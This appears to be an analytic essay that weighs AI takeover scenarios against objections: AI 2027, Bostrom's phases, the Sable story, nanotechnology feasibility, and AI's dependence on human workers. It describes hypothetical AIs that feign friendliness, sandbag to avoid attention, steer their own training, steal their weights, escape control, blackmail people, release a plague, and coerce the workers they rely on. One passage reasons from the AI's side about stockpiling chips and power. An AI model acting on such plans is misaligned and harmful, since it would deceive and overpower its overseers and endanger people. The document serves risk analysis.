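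Now suppose the Chinese AI is just as likely to be misaligned. A Chinese win then leads to a takeover a quarter of the time, and the expected loss from stopping is 0.4 × (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 0.5, the same as from carrying on. Distrust of the rival's AI therefore weakens the case for stopping alone, but it strengthens the case for both sides to stop together, which would avoid both dangers while it lasted.

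The AI Futures Project now recommends a joint slowdown of this kind. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" and for companies to be open about everything except their model weights. It also listed obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China, and Kokotajlo said the audience would probably not listen. A reader of the plan objected that politicians frightened of AI companies might nationalise them. That would remove the competition between American companies but leave the race with China.

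### Criticisms and changed dates

Some critics object to the way *AI 2027* presents its claims. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls it very effective as fiction but says that its charts and citations make it look like science. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses it as a "speculative smorgasbord of national security concerns". The scenario's authors agree that much of it is guesswork, and compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They defend the detail by arguing that readers would have learned much less from an abstract claim that a clever AI would find a way to win. This is a fair defence of writing scenarios, but vivid detail can make a long chain of guesses feel more likely than it is.

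Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more specific objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters and disease sensors. He estimates that better air, rapid detection and stronger immune defences could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. Even imperfect defences can help, because an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

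Buterin admits that this works only if Consensus-1 doesn't run everyone's local security, can't disable it by hacking and doesn't control what people believe. In the Race ending, people have already given up most of that protection. There is no second-strongest AI by 2030, because both countries replaced their own AIs with Consensus-1. The objection is therefore more about whether the whole world would come to depend on one system than about the final attack. Buterin concludes that racing to build a single dominant AI is itself dangerous, because it removes the means of resisting that AI if it turns out to be misaligned.

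The agreement between the American and Chinese AIs is another weak point. Agent-5, the American AI, is far more capable than its Chinese counterpart when they make their pact, so it is unclear why it would share power instead of helping America win and then taking everything. AI 2027 says neither AI wants to risk a fight, but a large enough lead would make that risk small.

Other critics think *AI 2027* is too hopeful. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that only the Race ending is realistic and that the Slowdown ending depends on wildly optimistic miracles.

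Many readers of *AI 2027* objected that 2027 was too soon, and its authors have moved their dates both later and earlier. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's earlier model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

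The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses". That method extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. They added a method based on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

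In November 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic led to a much larger change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This restores much of the original timetable for AI research, but it doesn't show that armies would hand over their weapons or governments would waive the rules for robot factories within the following year, as the Race ending requires.

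## The view that new technology would make an industrial build-up unnecessary

In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, people spend years building the AI's factories, and early on they could still change their minds. An AI much better at science than any human might find a quicker way. If it could invent microscopic machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight, it could start with one laboratory and a few helpers, and it would not have to compete within the human economy for long.

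### Covert preparation, then open action

Nick Bostrom set out the standard sequence for an AI takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, lists four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better and better at improving itself. Second, the AI eventually does most of this work without them, and its abilities rise very quickly. Third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they can't resist.

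Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that outperforms every individual scientist might still lack the technology research superpower. But an AI might need only one superpower to begin with, because if it were very good at AI research, it could give itself the others.

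Bostrom also argues that a fairly small improvement in brains made humans far more powerful than other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much larger increases in brain size earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. Some of Grace's readers thought that humans stood apart because they could pass on knowledge, so that skills built up over generations. That explanation would also count against Davis's side, because AI systems can share what they learn by copying files.

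### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are much more confident than Bostrom. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. They illustrate this with a story about an AI named Sable, which SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells in detail.

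Sable's developer, Galvanic, runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Sable also influences its own further training so that later copies will follow its plan. Once companies start using these copies, the copies steal Sable's weights and obtain 2,000 chips through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing time.

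Over the next two months Sable's copies earn wages as remote freelancers, run scams and befriend lonely people. They pay or persuade people to do what software can't, and one helper keeps robots for them in a remote barn. They also bribe researchers and fund laboratories. But Sable still depends on human workers, and it can't safely make itself much smarter, because retraining might change its goals. When rival AI projects begin to threaten it, it releases an engineered disease and helps treat the survivors, who build robots to replace the dead. Three years after leaving Galvanic, it understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It then takes about a week to invent tiny factories better than those in living cells.

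Sable therefore gains control before it has any miraculous technology. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the story this way. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that their argument doesn't need such technology, although they think a superintelligence would probably have it. This protects their argument from objections about chemistry. But Sable's takeover does need a plague, a grateful public and years of humans building robots, which makes it much more like the handover in *AI 2027*.

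They present only the ending as a prediction. Like *AI 2027*, they compare a superhuman AI to a much better chess player, who can be expected to win even though nobody can predict the moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, and even the best program loses if it starts with few enough. An AI with 2,000 stolen chips starts with very little, so the comparison doesn't show how much intelligence it would need to make up the difference.

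Yudkowsky's earlier scenario gets to the new technology much faster. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published, an AI orders biological molecules from commercial laboratories and pays or persuades someone to combine them, without that person knowing who the customer is. The mixture forms a crude factory, which builds better machines, and these spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* likewise expects any period in which such an AI needs people to be brief. If the laboratories turned its orders down, the AI could start a cult or buy robots and set up a laboratory of its own, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*

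### Machines that copy themselves

Chemists usually make new molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and press them together in chosen places. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes a "nanofactory" that would work somewhat like a 3D printer, assembling simple ingredients from a data file. Open Philanthropy's version of the same review lists Drexler's proposed precision as about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Drexler told Open Philanthropy's researchers that the idea did not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object.

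Smaller machines can copy themselves faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) explains that small objects have more surface for their volume, so they can absorb more material for their weight. A machine a tenth as long as another of the same shape has ten times as much surface per gram. Yudkowsky and Soares say that machines like Drexler's could double in number every hour, using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. If the first one weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, their total weight would reach a million tons after 80 doublings, which would take a little over three days.

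A rough energy calculation suggests that sunlight allows growth this fast but limits how far it can go. Turning carbon dioxide into solid carbon takes about 33 megajoules per kilogram. If the machines captured 20 watts per square metre, perhaps a tenth of the average sunlight, they could make a layer of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre thick in about an hour and a half. Over the whole Earth, that layer would weigh nearly two billion tons. After that, new machines would shade the old ones, and a layer one centimetre thick would take almost two years. To keep doubling, the machines would need another source of energy, such as the fusion reactors that Sable builds.

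Two billion tons would still be more than enough for a takeover. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that airborne machines of this kind could block out the sky in less than three days. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a middling estimate, because some of its assumptions are too cautious and others aren't. They think the true limit could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. An AI with such machines would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, even if its rivals were only months behind.

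### What living cells prove

Algae run on sunlight and copy themselves. Many strains double in ten to twenty hours, and researchers recently developed one that doubles in just over two hours. Every cell contains ribosomes, which build proteins according to coded instructions. Some of those proteins help make other materials, such as bone and wood. So the laws of physics allow tiny, programmable machines that copy themselves.

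Yudkowsky and Soares treat cells as a minimum that engineers could greatly improve on. Proteins mostly hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Evolution also has to work through small changes that each help the organism, so it rarely produces a device that is useless until all its parts are in place, but an engineer can design one. Freitas, for example, designed an artificial red blood cell around a diamond pressure vessel, and calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume.

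These comparisons between living things and machines usually cover one ability at a time. Aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds, but birds can reproduce, while aircraft need mines, refineries and factories. Transistors are millions of times faster than brain cells, but making them takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. Cells prove that a machine can copy itself from simple materials, but no machine yet does this while also outperforming cells the way industrial machines do.

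A machine that can copy itself also can't necessarily build everything else. Davidson and Hadshar note that bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to build complex machines. Even fruit flies, which have brains and take days to double, may be too limited to rebuild an economy. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to arrive last, after AI has directed human workers and then built robot factories, though they say AI might develop it sooner.

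### The dispute over the chemistry

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. The introduction to C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003) recalls two problems he named, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first is that controlling a reaction means controlling several atoms at once in a very small space, and fingers made of atoms would be too thick to fit. The second is that the atoms would stick to the fingers, which then couldn't release them in the right place.

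In an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, Drexler replied that the proposed machines had no such fingers. They would position reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do, without gripping individual atoms. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and so can't make things like steel or crystals of silicon.

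This second argument is better than the first. Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle observe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that critics stopped calling molecular machines impossible once people pointed to the ones in cells, and argued instead that machines made of other materials would be different. Drexler's supporters see this as a retreat, but the objection is serious because cells are the main evidence that the idea works. *The New Atlantis* (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, but nobody has built one of the proposed factories either.

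### Trying it on diamond

The most detailed critique of Yudkowsky's version is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who examined researchers' attempts to build such things. "Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's phrase. The closest match in the scientific literature is diamondoid mechanosynthesis, building with diamond-like materials by pressing molecules into place. Freitas and Merkle started a project on it in the early 2000s. They hoped to demonstrate the method, assemble complex structures and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030.

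In one of their computer simulations, a tool tip carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and is meant to leave them there. The carbon bonds to the surface easily, but pulling the tip back tends to pull the carbon off with it. The physicist compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The placement failed four times out of five with a tip containing germanium, and every time with one containing silicon. This problem is very similar to Smalley's sticky fingers. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which the physicist finds hard to believe. The tips could also fuse together or pick up stray hydrogen, which would make them useless.

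Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface is so hard to work with that apparently only one group has ever imaged its atoms, and without an image nobody can tell whether a placement worked. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The physicist guesses that Drexler-style factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

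Several readers replied that the critique mostly concerns human research, while Yudkowsky's claim concerns a superintelligence. That is true of the 60-year guess, which assumes no rapid improvement in AI, but any designer would still face the problem of the tool tips. Another reader argued that an AI wouldn't need diamond, because heavily engineered bacteria could be enough. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues more broadly that biology leaves many elements and designs unused, so the gains could be large even if Drexler's own plans fail.

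The readers also disagreed about how much it matters if nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's favourite example, fails. One compared it to a warning that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. If the boilers turn out to be sound and the person then warns about a sandbar instead, passengers should worry a bit less. Another said the real warning was about a saboteur on board, and the boilers were only an example. But Yudkowsky picked nanotechnology because the case for it looked especially well worked out, so if it fails, a rapid takeover should seem at least somewhat less likely. Its failure would matter much less for slower routes that use ordinary robots and weapons.

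### Whether thinking can replace experiments

An AI that thinks very fast would still have to wait for test results. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, where they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, but no car could cut it below an hour. By the same reasoning, if a project would take human scientists 60 years, including 15 years of waiting for tests, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need 15 years.

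People who hold this view also expect an AI to shorten the testing. It could get more out of existing data, run many quick tests at once, or build equipment that does experiments faster. It could also design a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. One of their examples is general relativity, which astronomers took years to test during an eclipse, though careful thinkers could already see that it explained known oddities in Mercury's orbit.

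Einstein was looking for an unknown law, though. Physicists already know the equations that govern chemistry, but nobody can solve them exactly for anything complicated. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* says that good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and that much laboratory time is spent working out why the last experiment failed. A reader pointed out that a patient AI could easily wait a few weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early thanks to better methods, but that is a fairly modest reduction from the planned fifteen.

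### What recent results in mathematics and biology change

People have underestimated what AI could work out before. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then largely solved that problem, and AI has since produced new results in mathematics and protein design. The claim that a purely intellectual problem will hold AI up for 60 years therefore deserves much less confidence than it did a few years ago.

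Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The same abilities might produce much better chemical simulations, but checking that a sample is clean or that a tool tip has released its carbon requires physical measurements. AlphaFold 2 learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and no comparable collection exists for machines made of diamond.

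Protein design is closer to what Yudkowsky's scenario needs. A designed protein has to work in a laboratory as well as on a computer. An AI can be very useful here even if most of its designs fail, because a laboratory can test many of them and keep the ones that work.

Building a whole machine is harder. Suppose, as an illustration, that it needs ten new parts, and that each design for a part has an independent 10% chance of working. If the AI can test the parts separately, trying 45 designs for each, or 450 in all, gives it about a 92% chance of finding a working version of every part. If it can test only the finished machine, a single design has a one in ten billion chance of working. Real parts would also have to fit together and keep working, which is harder than passing separate tests. So an AI would have to become far more reliable at design or find a way to test its machine piece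 by piece. The second option seems more likely to work early on, but it would require a well-equipped laboratory and people or robots to run it, and would give others more time to notice.

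## The view that AI will long depend on people

An AI needs people for almost everything that keeps it running. They staff the laboratories, operate the power stations, replace failed servers and make the chips. If an AI killed these people, it would soon stop working. A misaligned AI would therefore have a strong reason to leave people alone until machines could do all this work, which might take decades. How well this dependence protects people depends on how long the automation takes, and on whether an AI could control people while it still needed them.

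### What self-sufficient AI would need

In January 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already artificial general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought it was not, and proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone that would be harder to argue about. Under the definition in her Planned Obsolescence post, an AI population must be able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely without people. The population includes its chips, power supply, industry and robots.

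Without people, AIs would find it hard just to keep running. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and replace parts as they wore out. To grow, the AIs could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could make no more gains this way, they would need new hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers (the thin discs on which manufacturers make chips) and run the lithography machines that print circuits onto the wafers with light. The new chips would need new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond what humans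 know.

Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people still maintained the power stations by hand, an AI clever enough to run them might run out of electricity before it could build the robots needed to maintain them. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether one exists, because people will still be doing odd jobs throughout the industry and it will be unclear how much those jobs matter.

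### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a finer scale, which measures how far an industry's output would fall if all the people in it stopped work. Farming output would still fall by 100%. Tractors and harvesters make farmers far more productive, but they need people to run them.

AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A person working with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting all of their own program's moves, but the person adds nothing.

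Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, their equipment suppliers, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. In April 2026 she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thought the resulting systems could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

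In November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI was helping researchers, using METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research work, because research also needs computing power for experiments and new ideas get harder to find. She roughly estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast.

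A tenfold speed-up from AI does not by itself show that AI can match these researchers, or even do their work adequately. Without AI, the researchers would lose nine-tenths of their effective labour. But if AI agents working alone eventually got stuck, removing the researchers would stop the research entirely, just as removing farmers would stop farming. There is some evidence that agents do get stuck. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research.

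Adequacy in production would also not be enough for self-sufficiency, because chips wear out. Suppose factories make new chips equal to half the world's stock each year, and each chip lasts six years, so about a sixth of the stock wears out annually. If removing people cut chip output by 90%, new chips would equal only 5% of the stock each year, and the AI population would shrink. Output could fall by at most two-thirds if the population were to hold steady.

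### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* compares losing to a superintelligence to everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, replies that if this happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself. The electricity grid would fail for lack of operators and spare parts. The AI's chips, which last about five to seven years, would wear out with nobody to replace them.

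A very capable AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure without practice. An AI with long-term goals would take a huge risk by killing everyone before testing whether it could make chips. Testing this first would give people a better chance of noticing because, as AI Impacts points out, a chip factory is much easier to detect than a hidden goal. The AI could instead persuade or force skilled workers to help while it learned, but those workers live in many countries, and it would need the cooperation of nearly all the relevant ones. An AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seek power.

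This is a good argument against a sudden attack under present conditions, but a weaker one against an attack by a patient AI. In Yudkowsky's own scenario, the AI already has self-replicating machines when it strikes. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits until robots run much of the economy, and Sable leaves survivors who build robots for it.

The argument may also exaggerate how much an AI would need at the start. One reader complained that AI Impacts had missed some obvious partial solutions because it had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. For example, an AI might run on a tenth of the existing chips and store the rest as spares. If each tenth lasted six years in use and stored chips did not deteriorate, the supply would last sixty years. Electricity is a more urgent problem, since a grid without operators could fail very quickly. But with people gone, the AI would need only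 a small part of the power the world now generates, and it could install solar panels and batteries at a few sites beforehand. It would still depend partly on people until robots could maintain this equipment.

People might not treat it as a warning if an AI practiced running a chip plant, because companies would gladly pay for an AI that could do this. The AI could therefore learn the necessary skills openly.

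### Hands and repairs

In their debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree greatly about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots from Starship carrying lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, although they needed no great technical breakthrough. Lee suspects that maintenance and repair costs kept profits low. He also cites Waymo's self-driving cars, which handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago and then took years to handle most of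 the rest.

He also thinks that robot hands are nowhere near good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a human hand feels, and so have no such data for training robots. But robots may not need to copy the hand exactly. Self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

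Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, so better AI could make a lot of existing hardware useful fairly quickly. Epoch AI research cited by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, gives this view some support. It found that the largest models for robot manipulation train on only about 1% of the compute that leading models in other fields use. Data seems to be the main shortage, and robots would collect more of it as companies put them to work. If the missing data is about touch, though, companies would first need better robotic hands and sensors to collect it.

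Simple household tasks may be a useful early test. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, even though he expects full automation to take until about 2040. That would be impressive, but occasional failures matter less in folding laundry than in running a power grid, where they could cause power cuts.

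Making robots durable may be harder than making them dexterous. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. The body also heals after a cut, and nobody knows how to make steel and plastic do that. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but no engineer can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Lee thinks matching the human body might likewise require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

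Frequent breakdowns matter less if robots can repair one another without much work. Suppose a robot fails after every 100 hours of work, and fixing it takes another robot 20 hours. Repairs then take up a fifth of all robot labour, which an AI could probably tolerate. If each repair took 100 hours, including the work of making spare parts, the robots would have no time for anything else.

Even with a good prototype, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots. Steady growth would take roughly that long, since an industry that doubled its output every year would need about thirteen years to go from 10,000 robots a year to 100 million. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly factories could expand.

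Lee concedes that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, especially if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. A boom in such robots would make him think self-sufficiency was closer. Cotra adds that AI might skip humanoid robots by developing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it could take decades.

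### Skills that nobody has written down

A further problem is that much of the chip industry's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and find it hard to explain. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know some very specific thing, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

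Cotra has two answers to this. An AI could learn these skills before the workers disappeared, because companies would make money by training it to do the workers' jobs. Or it could become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Her first answer depends on how profitable the training would be. Lee is not sure that replacing the workers would make a chip plant much faster, and he suspects that the plants have already automated most of the routine work. The remaining work may be fixing odd faults in the middle of the night, which would be hard to train an AI to do because each fault is rare. Cotra replies that the main gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make, and a shortage of trained staff is one of the usual obstacles to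 building plants in America. This demand gives companies a strong reason to record what their experts know, but less reason to record the expertise behind the thousands of minor parts and materials that the plants also need.

For physical tasks, Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots. Programmers once automated mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time. Then AI systems trained on very broad data learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern. Her record on software is weak evidence about whether Lee is wrong about robots, because software tasks need no hands or spare parts, but it suggests that she is not usually too optimistic. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In *I underestimated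 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March the estimated task length had already reached about 12 hours, and that she thought her forecast was much too low.

### How many people an AI would need

An AI could become dangerous well before it could do without people entirely. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society in roughly this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would need tens of millions of workers. He also hoped people would not put up with such an arrangement.

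His main reason is that the remaining jobs are scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there fails. Suppose the industries that support AI employ 20 million people and robots take over 99% of the work. 200,000 people could do the rest if it were all in one place. But if it is spread over 300,000 sites that each need someone on hand day and night, with four people sharing each post, the AI would need 1.2 million people, most of whom would spend their shifts waiting.

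An AI could reduce this number by closing sites. It would not need most products that people buy, and it could stockpile materials or send repair crews between mines. But its workers would still need food, housing and medicine, so it could not close everything that serves people.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it could perhaps find enough willing helpers or coerce people into helping, which would be much harder if it needed a million.

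### How fast institutions change

Robots that can do a job are not always used for it. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think this transformation will happen only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to look for ways to make testing faster. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but allows that AI which rapidly improves itself could change this.

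Militaries can be slow to adopt new technology. Steckler (2026) notes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and that the US nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Cotra doubts that such obstacles would hold up the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the technology worked. AI companies like new technology, face little regulation and already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier moved too slowly, they could do its work themselves. This argument is persuasive for chip design and data centres, but less so for mines and electricity grids, which need permits and serve many other customers. An AI company would struggle to take over all of these unless a government waived the rules, as the American and Chinese governments do in *AI 2027*.

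### Ruling people it still needs

The most important objection to this view is Cotra's own point that an AI might control people without being able to replace them. Kings, for example, ruled farmers while depending on them for food. Coefficient Giving cites Cotra but calls self-sufficiency a prerequisite for any durable takeover, because an AI that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. However, an AI could control those people without harming them.

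An AI might also be able to seize power long before it could do without human workers. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he and Cotra are both roughly right, AI could be strong enough to take control for several years while still needing people to run the power stations.

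Workers would have some leverage during those years. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people because they need people's help, an AI that needed workers would also have to offer them something. But workers could use this leverage only if enough of them refused to work at the same time. That would be difficult if the AI controlled their pay and the news they read, or if they did not know whom they were working for. A few hundred engineers at an essential chip plant might have more power than millions of people whom the AI could easily replace.

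Dependence would not protect everyone, either. An AI that needed 10 million workers would depend on about one person in 800. Even if each worker needed nine other people to provide food, medical care and so on, the total would be 100 million, or about one in 80. The AI would have a practical reason to keep those people alive, but not the rest.

People may come to depend on AI as well. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects that police will need AI to catch criminals who use it, and that every army will eventually need AI to defend against other countries' AI-run armies. A country that switched off its AI would then be defenceless. People and AI would both lose if either cut the other off, and the AI might be better at preventing the other side from trying.

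A Live Science article jokes that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of people, since they already work day and night to build its server farms and are "pretty cheap too". This argument holds only while people remain cheaper than robots. Once AI reached supremacy in production, keeping people at work would reduce output.

People could try to keep AI dependent on them. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested banning humanoid robots and others that can do physical jobs only people can do now, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Coefficient Giving also asks whether AI's reliance on people could be strengthened. A general ban would be very expensive, because the same robots could do much useful work, and any country that ignored it would gain an advantage. It might be more practical to reserve a few essential jobs for people, such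 as restarting power stations or maintaining the machines that make chips. This would help only if those people were free to refuse and the AI could not quickly train robots to replace them.

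## The view that an AI would do better to trade or leave

An AI that needs people could pay them instead of trying to rule them. Most countries and companies with conflicting interests never go to war, because fighting is expensive and destroys some of what each side wants. Some writers expect a misaligned AI to recognize this too. It might buy what it wants, keep out of people's way, or move its industry somewhere people don't live.

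Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, uses examples from biology to argue for this view. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops, mostly avoid jellyfish, and ignore plankton. People could come close to wiping out jellyfish if they wanted to, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. Fighting also tends to do attackers more harm the longer it goes on, because desperate opponents hit back. Brennan-Marquez concludes that an AI is highly unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people, because greater ability would make it better at avoiding conflict as well as at winning.

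Jellyfish and plankton are weak examples because they have little that people want. Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has been very bad for many rainforest species, whose habitat people did want. An AI that needed land for solar panels would be more like the loggers who cleared that habitat, because it would want something people have.

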